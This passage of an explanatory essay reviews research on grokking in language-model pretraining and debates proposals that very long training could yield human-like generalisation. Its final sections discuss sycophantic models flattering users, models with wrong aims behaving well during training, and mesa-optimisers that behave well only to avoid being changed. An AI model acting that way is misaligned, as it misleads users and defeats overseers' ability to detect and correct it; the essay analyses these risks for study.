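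They then grouped texts that the model had memorised at the same checkpoint, grouped questions in the same way, and paired each group of texts with the group of questions closest to it in meaning. In all four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model had memorised later. Across whole subjects, accuracy in mathematics and programming began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many more texts than it needed for common sense or chemistry.

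### Two measures of a text's path through the experts

To find out what changes during the delay, Li, Fan and Zhou traced the routes that memorised texts take through the experts. In each layer, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them, then selected from the top until the chosen experts accounted for 70% of the total weight. A text's pathway is the list of experts chosen in each layer, in order.

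The **pathway distance** between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text's pathway into the other's. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3 and 5, deleting expert 1 makes them match, which adds one to the distance.

**Pathway consistency** is calculated for a single text. The router stores a list of numbers for each expert. In each layer, the measure averages the lists of the experts the text uses, weighted by how much it uses each one. Pathway consistency is how similar these averages are between neighbouring layers.

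Early in pretraining, nearly all texts followed the same pathway through the model. Their pathways diverged as the model memorised them, then converged again even though their loss had stopped falling. This convergence was strongest in the early layers, while pathways in the final layer grew further apart. Consistency also kept improving after the loss had settled.

To check whether the router was becoming more uniform for all text, the researchers measured the distance between mathematical texts and programs. It fluctuated without a trend, so texts came to share pathways only with others of their own kind. This is good evidence that the model reorganised how it processes familiar material while the loss on that material stayed flat.

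Both measures followed benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. Training loss did much worse. However, the researchers used only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun to rise, and there were fewer than ten of these. Several of the rank correlations equal 0.9487, a value that as few as four checkpoints can produce. In such a short series, almost anything that changes steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. The researchers also proved that simpler routing gives a better guarantee on new data, but only for a one-layer model whose router never changes, whereas the OLMoE results concern routes that change during training.

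### Grokking or ordinary generalisation

In grokking, a network fits its training examples but at first fails on new examples of the same task. OLMoE was trained to predict text and tested on answering questions, which is a different task. A model can predict the next word of a mathematics page well and still be unable to solve a mathematics problem.

In a single pass through the training data, the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on that text. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge this, and say that earlier work might have counted such cases as generalisation. The model may not have memorised anything in these cases, since a low loss on text it hasn't trained on shows that it can predict text of that kind.

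Some of the delay also comes from the method. Grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model begins to answer them reliably guarantees a jump in accuracy at that checkpoint. The length of the delay depends on which texts the researchers paired with those questions, and similarity in meaning doesn't show that the texts taught the model to answer them. The timing is also coarse because the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart.

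A simpler explanation is that hard questions require several skills that the model learns separately. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 60% of the time, it solves about 8% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves about 77%. Accuracy on whole problems therefore jumps late even though each step improves gradually. Mathematics and programming would improve last because they need more steps. This explanation fits the benchmark results at least as well as grokking does. It doesn't explain why the pathways converge, but internal changes can accompany ordinary learning too.

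Morris and colleagues also use "grokking" for something without a delay. They trained models on datasets of increasing size and found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then begin to generalise and memorise individual examples less. This compares models trained on different amounts of data, so it resembles the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues more than a late improvement in one network.

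In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the OLMoE study has no validation split, and that its fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining. Their own test, which is closer to the original definition of grokking, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the sisters sing" and "the sisters sings". They count the model as correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they find the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the words needed to judge it. Pairs whose phrase appears word for word in the pretraining text are training examples, and the rest are test examples.

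The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. On five of the six grammatical contrasts that suited the method, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs earlier than on unexposed ones. The researchers compared this gap with the gaps from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs. For each of the five contrasts, the gap was significant in at least two of three training runs. There was no gap on the sixth contrast.

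So there is a real lag between phrases a model has seen and phrases it hasn't. But random divisions don't rule out that the phrases it has seen are easier for another reason, such as containing more common words. The lag also occurs very early in training. The models processed about 200 million tokens, which for the 60-million-parameter model is 3.3 tokens per parameter, a sixth of the compute-optimal amount. The lag therefore isn't evidence about what happens when a model trains for an unusually long time.

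### How representations change across checkpoints

Effective rank mostly falls around the time of grokking in small networks, but in language models it falls, rises and falls again. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it in two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. They fed about 10,000 pieces of text into each checkpoint, took the last layer's representation of each text's final token, and calculated the effective rank of these representations. Their version uses the variance along each direction, which corresponds to squaring the singular values.

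| Phase | Effective rank | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm-up**, while the learning rate rises | collapses | very little; its output is repetitive |
| **Expansion** | grows two- to threefold | which short phrases are common |
| **Compression** | falls | to use longer stretches of context |

The loss fell steadily throughout. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, further expansion and compression occurred later in training, so there may be no final phase.

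The researchers measured how far a model relies on common phrases by comparing its probabilities with those of a simple program. The program finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the pretraining text and counts what followed it there. On the trivia questions, that run was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. Agreement with the program rose during expansion, peaked near the end of that phase and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the trivia questions rose sharply at about the time of the peak, mostly during compression. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

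This looks like memorisation followed by a compact general solution, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it may help explain grokking. But they describe their findings as mainly correlational, and the cause may be less interesting, because they reproduced all three phases in a tiny linear model with no rule to discover. The phases required only cross-entropy loss, some tokens that were much more common than others, and fewer dimensions than tokens. The model first separates the common tokens, which takes up more and more directions. It then has to fit the rare tokens into directions already in use, and the strongest directions grow fastest. The compression disappeared when the researchers made all tokens equally common or gave the model enough dimensions. A fall in effective rank during pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a simpler account of the world.

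A language model still relies on many directions after compression, whereas the network that adds modulo 113 works with only ten directions of its final matrix. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten directions of greatest variance in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 97% to 16%. Removing those ten and keeping all the others left its accuracy at 97%.

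A model can also use more directions to represent one concept while its representations compress overall. Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the representation of each ungrammatical sentence from that of its grammatical partner. After the models had generalised to phrases they had not been exposed to, these differences had a higher effective rank than before. The average difference also separated new grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones more accurately. The models evidently represented grammar more reliably and in more varied ways.

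Effective rank describes only the overall shape of the representations, while *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows individual features. It trains a single set of features to reconstruct the activity of several Pythia checkpoints at once, to show how much each feature matters at each one. One feature that detects the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A feature for "-ists" declined similarly. This decline in spelling detectors is consistent with the change in Cammarata's neuron from detecting the letters "iy" to detecting "do it yourself".

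Effective rank also rises and falls in the later stages of training. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose while the model trained on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. These results suggest that the lower rank went with more reliable answers and a narrower range of ideas.

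These measurements can show whether a model's internal structure changes, but none compares the model's representations with the known state of a world, so they can't show whether the structure comes to resemble that world more closely.

### When more text makes a model harder to adapt

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can improve a model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. This put it level with a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

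This seems to happen because the weights become more sensitive to change as training continues. The researchers added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models trained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first, the improvement from longer training outweighs the added damage, but eventually the damage grows faster.

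They saw no such harm in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the harm in the smaller model began around 2,500. By that ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. But the ratio can't be the only factor. Liquid AI describes its model trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter, as better than an earlier version trained on 10 trillion, although the company also added reinforcement learning.

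Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate matters more than the amount of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in both learning rate and amount of text. The two can be separated in the open models SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat as they trained on more text at a constant learning rate, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the amount the model forgot during fine-tuning and the change in its representations both jumped at the same point.

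At a high learning rate, the weights can settle only where the loss is fairly flat, because large steps would throw them out of a narrow valley. Small steps let them settle into narrow valleys, from which fine-tuning dislodges them more easily. The conclusion stated in the title of *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is consistent with this.

This is convincing for SmolLM3, though Rofin and colleagues note that their evidence is technically correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The amount of text may still play a part. In their experiments on small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of more text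 from that of the learning rate.

Developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned models to the same loss, those trained with lower rates forgot less and their representations changed less. Stronger weight decay during pretraining also helps, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which compares models of up to 4 billion parameters.

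Narrow training can do much more damage if the new data are nothing like the old. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model that continued training on time series (sequences of measurements). The effective rank of its text representations fell from about 165 to about 25, and its predictions of text got worse. The rank of its time-series representations fell much less. In this case the fall in rank was due to forgetting, though it might look like the simplification that happens late in the training of a grokked network.

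### Repeated passes over limited text

Pretraining comes closest to the conditions for grokking when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. Researchers study this because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. The loss on new text usually falls for a number of passes and then rises, and most of the recent work is about postponing the rise.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same billion tokens of web text. With the usual large batches, the larger model performed best after 8 passes. Smaller batches delayed this peak, probably because each update uses fewer examples and is therefore noisier, which makes it harder to overfit the training text. Min delayed the peak further by cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass and by applying weight decay to the embeddings, which the model also used to produce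 its output.

| | Best number of passes, 153 million parameters | Best number of passes, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss on new text, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large batches** | 40 | 8 | 3.124 |
| **Best batch size** | 112 | 20 | 2.977 |
| **Best batch size and adapted method** | 240 | 32 | 2.946 |

Overall, the larger model improved from the equivalent of choosing among about 23 equally likely tokens to choosing among 19. This gain is useful when text is scarce, but most of it came from the batch size and little from the last 12 passes. Training with small batches is also slow. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters would need over 20 years to reach its best point on 10 trillion tokens.

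Weight decay, which is important for grokking, also helps when language models train on repeated data. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the common setting of 0.1 didn't prevent overfitting in ordinary language models, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the estimated harm from repetition by about 70%, though the harm still accelerated with more repetition.

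*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 257 million parameters on only 100 million tokens. Without strong weight decay, ordinary models got much worse after many passes over the data, while diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, did not. With strong weight decay, the two kinds performed nearly equally, at 3.42 and 3.48. Hiding words at random evidently has some of the same effect as weight decay. So do small batches, since Min found that weight decay needed much less adjustment at the best batch size than with large batches.

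In grokking, the loss on new examples rises and then comes down again. Min's runs show the rise but no second fall. They don't rule out a later fall, because they lasted a few hundred passes through the data at most, whereas the division network of Power and colleagues made about 100,000. But that network could learn a single exact rule, while no rule would predict every token of web text, so even a model that understood the text perfectly could lower its training loss further by memorising.

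A rough calculation compares the models' capacity with how much they would have to memorise. At a loss of 2.946, each token contains about 4.3 bits that the model can't predict, which adds up to 4.3 billion bits for the whole training text. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, the model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 5.4 billion bits, enough to memorise all of it. The model with 153 million parameters can store only about an eighth of it. This may be why the smaller model benefited from 240 passes and the larger one from only 32. A far larger model trained on equally little text, as one proposal for human-like understanding requires, would have even more room to memorise.

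## The argument that longer training would bring human-like understanding

The pseudonymous blogger Gwern proposed training an enormous model on very little text in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). Gwern contrasts language models, which remember vast amounts but make strange mistakes, with people, who forget most of what they read but generalise well. Gwern suspects that heavy memorising keeps models from finding more general solutions, and that a different kind of training could push them out of the memorising solution.

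Gwern finished the essay in June 2026. Gwern gives the subject the highest importance rating but rates the thesis "unlikely" to be right overall, one step below "possible" on Gwern's scale.

### The argument and the recipe

The blogger Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, restates the argument without relying on comparisons with the brain. In outline, it runs as follows:

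1. Present language models generalise worse than people because they have not grokked their main domains.
2. Grokking needs a very large model, little data, and long, aggressive training.
3. AI laboratories do the opposite.
4. A training run that met these conditions might therefore produce human-like generalisation.

Goedecke uses "overtraining" to mean training past a perfect fit. The term usually means training on more text than is compute-optimal, and in that sense Gwern's model would be the opposite of overtrained.

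Gwern imagines a deep model with 10 trillion to more than 100 trillion parameters, all active for every token. It would train on about 100 million words, filtered to be as varied and as hard to memorise as possible. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to a very high value and fall again. While the rate is high, large updates throw the weights out of their current solution and the loss spikes. As it falls, the weights settle into a new and possibly better solution. Gwern calls this jump "catapulting".

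The two bloggers differ on how the training run would go. Gwern considers true grokking of a large language model impossible, because reaching zero training error and then training for long enough afterwards would cost too much, and suggests catapulting as a faster alternative. Goedecke expects ordinary grokking, with the training loss near zero for weeks or months before anything improves. Goedecke also wants the model to memorise as much as it can so that it has more to generalise from, while Gwern expects the finished model to remember little of its data. Gwern is unclear about how long training should last, proposing a test with "relatively few steps" but also saying that such models need long training.

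A rough calculation supports Gwern's view of the compute required. Goedecke estimates that an ordinary training run with 50 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens takes about six million GPU-hours. Compute grows with parameters times tokens, so one pass over 100 million words (roughly 130 million tokens) with 100 trillion parameters would take about 1% as much. A hundred passes would take about as much as the ordinary run. Training for 100,000 passes, the number used for the division network in the original grokking experiment, would take 100,000 GPUs about seven years.

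### Do models fall short because they have not grokked?

People seem to need far less text than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who takes in about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Goedecke adds that models make mistakes that no person of similar ability would make.

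Part of the gap may come from what people know before they start. Gwern points out that networks learn about as efficiently as people in some narrower comparisons, including games altered so that players can't use their prior knowledge. Patel replies that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is too small to store the weights of a trained network. But the genome could specify a good way of learning, which would give people an advantage unrelated to grokking.

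AI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 weaken the claim that present models generalise poorly. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. A model that could only recombine memorised fragments could hardly have produced it. Much of Gwern's essay was written when GPT-4 was a leading model, and it proposed arithmetic as a test because models still failed at it in odd ways.

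However, the proof doesn't show that models learn efficiently. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, because a program can check many answers and developers can train a model on its successful attempts. So a model can do original work in mathematics and still need far more examples than a person to learn a new field.

Even if models generalise worse than people, a failure to grok may not be the reason. Goedecke considered the evidence for grokking in pretraining and found it hard to distinguish from ordinary generalisation. Goedecke takes the claim that language models haven't grokked to mean that at least one more giant leap in generalisation is still to come. The premise is then nearly circular, because the only evidence that models haven't grokked is that they generalise worse than people. An independent test would be to check whether a model still relies on memorised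 answers when it could learn a rule that produces them.

### What grokking requires

In modular arithmetic, a smaller training set lengthens the delay before the network generalises, and below the critical dataset size, weight decay favours memorising however long training lasts. A small dataset makes the delay easier to see without improving the final solution. These small experiments therefore don't support the idea that grokking needs little data.

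Gwern partly allows for this by asking for text that is hard to memorise, citing the two-hop experiments of Wang and colleagues. Those networks learned to chain facts when the training data contained many combinations for each single fact. A varied collection of only 100 million words would contain few combinations of most facts, so it might lack the examples a network needs to learn a rule.

Another reason Gwern wants a very large model is robustness to small changes in images. A network separates one class of images from another with a boundary made of many flat pieces. If there are too few pieces, the boundary follows the classes only roughly, and a tiny change to a picture can push it into the wrong class. Gwern cites a theory that robust networks need far more parameters than usual, at least a hundred times more for a standard image collection. Fitting every piece separately would take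 an impossible amount of data, so Gwern hopes that catapulting would find smooth boundaries without that much data. The theory gives a reason to expect larger models to be more robust, but it gives no reason to expect high learning rates to replace the missing data.

The aggressive part of the recipe rests on a doubtful account of grokking. In Gwern's account, a network stays in a narrow memorising solution until regularisation pushes it out, and then drifts or jumps to a distant, wider region that contains the general solution. The progress measures for modular addition show a more gradual change, in which the general circuit grows while the memorised answers are still in place. Gwern also doubts that weight decay is enough, on the grounds that it moves the weights too little, but weight decay is the best-tested cause of grokking. Sudden large updates triggered generalisation in some runs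 without weight decay, but slowed grokking in runs with it.

Several experiments also eliminated the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, either by improving the data or by stopping the network from scaling up its logits. If a more human-like solution exists, a network may be able to reach it without a long plateau.

### What laboratories do

The claim that laboratories do the opposite is largely correct for pretraining. According to *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025), GPT-3 was trained on slightly fewer than two tokens per parameter in 2020, and Llama-3-8B on just under 2,000 in 2024. Goedecke thinks the laboratories probably haven't tried Gwern's plan in secret, partly because Gwern might have heard about it if they had. This is weak evidence, but no public model comes close to the proposed size.

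Later stages of training are narrower and more repetitive. Patel notes that in reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. But each attempt produces new text, so this differs from the repeated training on a fixed dataset that leads to grokking.

### The closest experiments

Goedecke mentions two pieces of evidence against the proposal. One is BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train a good language model on very little text. Goedecke judges that four years of entries have produced no great leap in generalisation. The other is an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data, apparently the one in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

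Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, and measured how much repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, they estimate that the training is worth about

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

new tokens. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over new text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5. However often a model repeats the text, the total never exceeds 16U.

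This is weak evidence against Gwern. The formula assumes the value of repetition declines smoothly, so it can't represent a late jump. It also leaves out the harm from very many passes, which Muennighoff and colleagues observed but attributed to insufficient regularisation. Their largest model was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, or about five different tokens per parameter, which is very different from the conditions Gwern proposes. That run shows moderate repetition does little harm.

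Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, came closer. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes or too many parameters made the models worse on new text. The researchers then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and larger models now did consistently better. With N in billions of parameters, the loss on new text followed

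0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43.

The table compares their largest model with the grokking experiment and with Gwern's proposal.

| | Parameters | Training data | Parameters per token or sum | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Division network** | 400,000 | 4,656 sums | 86 | about 100,000 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 0.0005 | about 1 |
| **Largest model of Kim and colleagues** | 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens | 7 | 8 |
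| **Gwern's proposal** | 100 trillion | about 130 million tokens | about 770,000 | unclear |

Gwern cites this work as consistent with the proposal. It supports using large models and heavy regularisation when text is scarce, but gives little support to very long training. The best runs lasted only 8 or 16 passes through the data, and more passes at the chosen settings didn't help.

The formula also predicts little benefit from making the model larger. It puts the loss at about 3.47 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.43 for an infinitely large one. This is the difference between choosing among 32 equally likely tokens and choosing among 31. The prediction extends a curve fitted to four models, so it can't rule out a sudden improvement at an untested size.

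Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their logits. Three models of 300 million parameters were enough to bring the loss below 3.43. A possible explanation they cite is that a single model tends to learn only one of several features that would each give the right answer, while separately trained models learn different ones. Using more models and making each one larger should match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. The results from these smaller models gave no sign that a single model of the size Gwern discusses would find all those features by itself.

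### How far size can replace data

Patel argues that a larger model of the present kind could never make up for the gap in data between models and people. The usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where E is the part that no model can remove. In compute-optimal training, moving a little computing power from parameters to data changes nothing, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would make the A/N^α term vanish. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss, so the model would need

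(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

times less data. With the exponents that Hoffmann and others fitted in 2022, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold, which Patel rounds to ten.

The formula describes single-pass training with standard settings, so other methods could do better. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating text can be as useful as having up to 16 times the original amount, and Kim and colleagues' best method saved a further factor of about five. Even if all three savings multiplied in full, the total saving would be about 700-fold, while the gap is at least 50,000-fold.

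These savings are measured by loss, which may not be the right measure of human-like learning. Gwern notes that even the small GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do, although people understand far more. A model could therefore improve greatly on hard, unusual problems while its average loss barely changed.

### Does language have a compact rule?

In the clearest cases of grokking, one short rule gives every answer. Goedecke calls it an open question whether language has rules this deep, but sees good reason to think it does, because its structure reflects both the world and the human mind.

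Some parts of language follow compact rules, such as the rule for forming English questions, which small transformers learned late in training. Other parts are arbitrary, such as irregular past tenses and the names of capital cities, and a model has to memorise them whatever else it has learned. Much of what a person understands about the world falls between the two, in loose patterns with many exceptions.

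A model might therefore learn many separate rules rather than one, with no obvious reason to learn them at the same time. Gwern expects different skills to emerge at about the same time if the text contains only the minimum data needed for each. But near that minimum, timing is extremely sensitive to the amount of data, as the original permutation experiment showed. Skills with slightly different amounts of relevant text would probably emerge at very different times, so the average improvement would look gradual.

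### What would count against the proposal?

Goedecke expects Gwern to answer that BabyLM and the 9-billion-parameter experiment used models that were too small and perhaps not trained for long enough. Gwern also warns that early attempts may fail because of bugs, poor settings or insufficient training time. Each explanation is reasonable, but a supporter of the argument could use them together to excuse any failed experiment.

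The objection about size has some merit. To match the proposed ratio of 770,000 parameters per token, a model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 1,300 tokens, which is far too little text to learn a language. A small experiment therefore cannot reproduce both the ratio and the amount of text. But grokking occurs in tiny networks, so it gives no reason to expect a threshold at 100 trillion parameters.

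Gwern proposes cheaper tests. One is to train models of different sizes on arithmetic and measure how fast their errors on the hardest 0.1% of problems fall as the models grow. Suppose the error rate is 0.5 × N^(−0.1) with standard training and 0.9 × N^(−0.2) with catapulting, where N is the size relative to the smallest model. At ten times the smallest size, catapulting is still worse, with 57% errors against 40%. The curves cross at about 357 times the smallest size, after which catapulting is better. Researchers could detect the steeper slope long before the curves crossed. They could then check whether the catapulted model contains a proper arithmetic algorithm.

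Gwern's other test is to train a small image network with unusual learning rates and see whether it becomes both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues already found that image networks can become robust late in training, but they didn't use Gwern's learning-rate schedule, so their result is better evidence for long training than for the unusual learning rates.

These tests could count against the proposal if researchers fixed the sizes, the number of passes and the hard problems in advance. Equal slopes over a thousandfold range of sizes would remove the main reason to pay for an enormous run. On language, researchers could keep the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues used and train single models with 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion parameters. If results on hard problems improved no faster than average loss, the claim that size and pressure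 bring a new kind of generalisation would look much less plausible. Success on arithmetic would show only that catapulting helps where a compact rule exists.

No language-model experiment has yet shown the predicted leap, so the argument depends more on the comparison with people than Goedecke's version suggests. Gwern's examples include childhood amnesia and savants who have extraordinary memories but struggle with abstraction. These examples fit the idea that memorising and generalising compete, but brains differ from language models in too many ways for such cases to show that size and training method are responsible.

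### Flat scores and hidden change

The best-supported AI safety argument drawn from grokking is that a model's test scores can stay flat while its internal structure changes, as happened for thousands of epochs in modular addition. A developer who saw no improvement on tests for a dangerous ability might wrongly conclude that it wasn't developing, and the ability could then appear suddenly between two tests.

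This is a good reason to examine models internally and test them often, but it doesn't yet provide a warning system. Researchers could compute the most informative progress measures only after decoding the finished circuit, and nobody could do that in advance for an unknown ability. A large model also learns many things at once. If many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve, developers have no visible plateau to guide their search.

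### Accurate concepts and good aims

Gwern's more hopeful claim is that a catapulted model trained on text about morality would learn the principles behind human values rather than memorise examples, and so might become a "genuinely moral AI". It would also be easier to interpret, because researchers could remove the surplus parameters and study the simple algorithms that remained. Gwern adds that this wouldn't solve the alignment problem in general.

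Better generalisation would help with some safety problems. A model may refuse a harmful request in its usual wording but comply when a user disguises it. A model that recognised the request in any form would be harder to trick. Concepts that match the world more closely might also be easier for people to recognise, particularly if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right.

But a model can represent human values accurately without acting on them. If developers reward a model whenever users approve of its answers, a better understanding of people would help it give honest advice, but also tell users what they want to hear. Such sycophancy needn't be a failure to generalise, since a model can flatter people as reliably in new situations as in familiar ones. The training data and rewards influence which aim the model learns, and more accurate concepts make it better at pursuing that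 aim.

Methods that improve a model's knowledge don't automatically improve its aims. A false belief about the world will sometimes lead the model to make wrong predictions, and training can then correct the belief. But if the model has the wrong aim and still behaves well throughout training, it makes no errors that would reveal the problem.

The claim about interpretability is more plausible for arithmetic than for language. Researchers could decode the modular addition circuit because it was compact and the mathematics was already known. Even then, networks combined the same circles in different ways, and it took several studies to work out which procedure each network used. A simplified language model might be easier to study than current ones, but researchers would still have to identify its aims. Finding an accurate concept of honesty inside the model wouldn't show that it was honest.

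### Could long training favour goal-seeking?

Some AI safety researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from grokking. They worry about mesa-optimisers, which are parts of a trained network that themselves search for actions to achieve some goal. A network might memorise the best action in each of a huge number of situations, but a general planner could produce the same actions from a description of the goal. If the planner took less capacity than the memorised actions, regularisation would favour it, just as weight decay favours a rule for addition over a table of answers.

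The planner could take over gradually, starting with a few situations in which it already chose the right action, provided that this saved more resources than were needed to implement the planner and recognise those situations. Any improvement in the planner would then let it take over more situations. Its goal would only need to produce the right actions during training, so it could differ from the intended goal elsewhere. In the most worrying version, the planner becomes capable enough to notice how training selects it and behaves well only to avoid being changed.

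Critics reply that grokking doesn't supply a mechanism for this, because the experiments differ too much from the training of large language models. The argument that training might favour optimisers because they are simple is also older than the research on grokking. The grokking experiments add the finding that regularisation can replace many memorised answers with one general circuit. The circuit for modular addition calculates an answer, but it doesn't compare possible actions or pursue a goal.

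A planner may also not be the efficient solution. Weight decay penalises large weights, not long descriptions, and a planner that is easy to describe might still need large weights, or more successive steps than the network has layers. A collection of simple habits could need smaller weights than either a planner or a complete list of memorised actions.

The concern about goals is stronger than the concern about planners. In the experiments on English questions, some training data led networks to learn the linear rule instead of the intended hierarchical one, which showed that a general rule needn't be the intended one. Long training could likewise favour a simple goal that matches the intended one only on the training examples.

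Researchers could test this by training small agents where two goals always lead to the same actions, such as reaching the green door and reaching the nearest door when the green door is always nearest. They would keep training long after the agents had learned the task, then test them where the green door is not the nearest. If longer training consistently moved the agents towards the intended goal, that would support Gwern's optimism. If it moved them towards whichever goal was easier to represent, the choice of training situations would matter more as generalisation improved.
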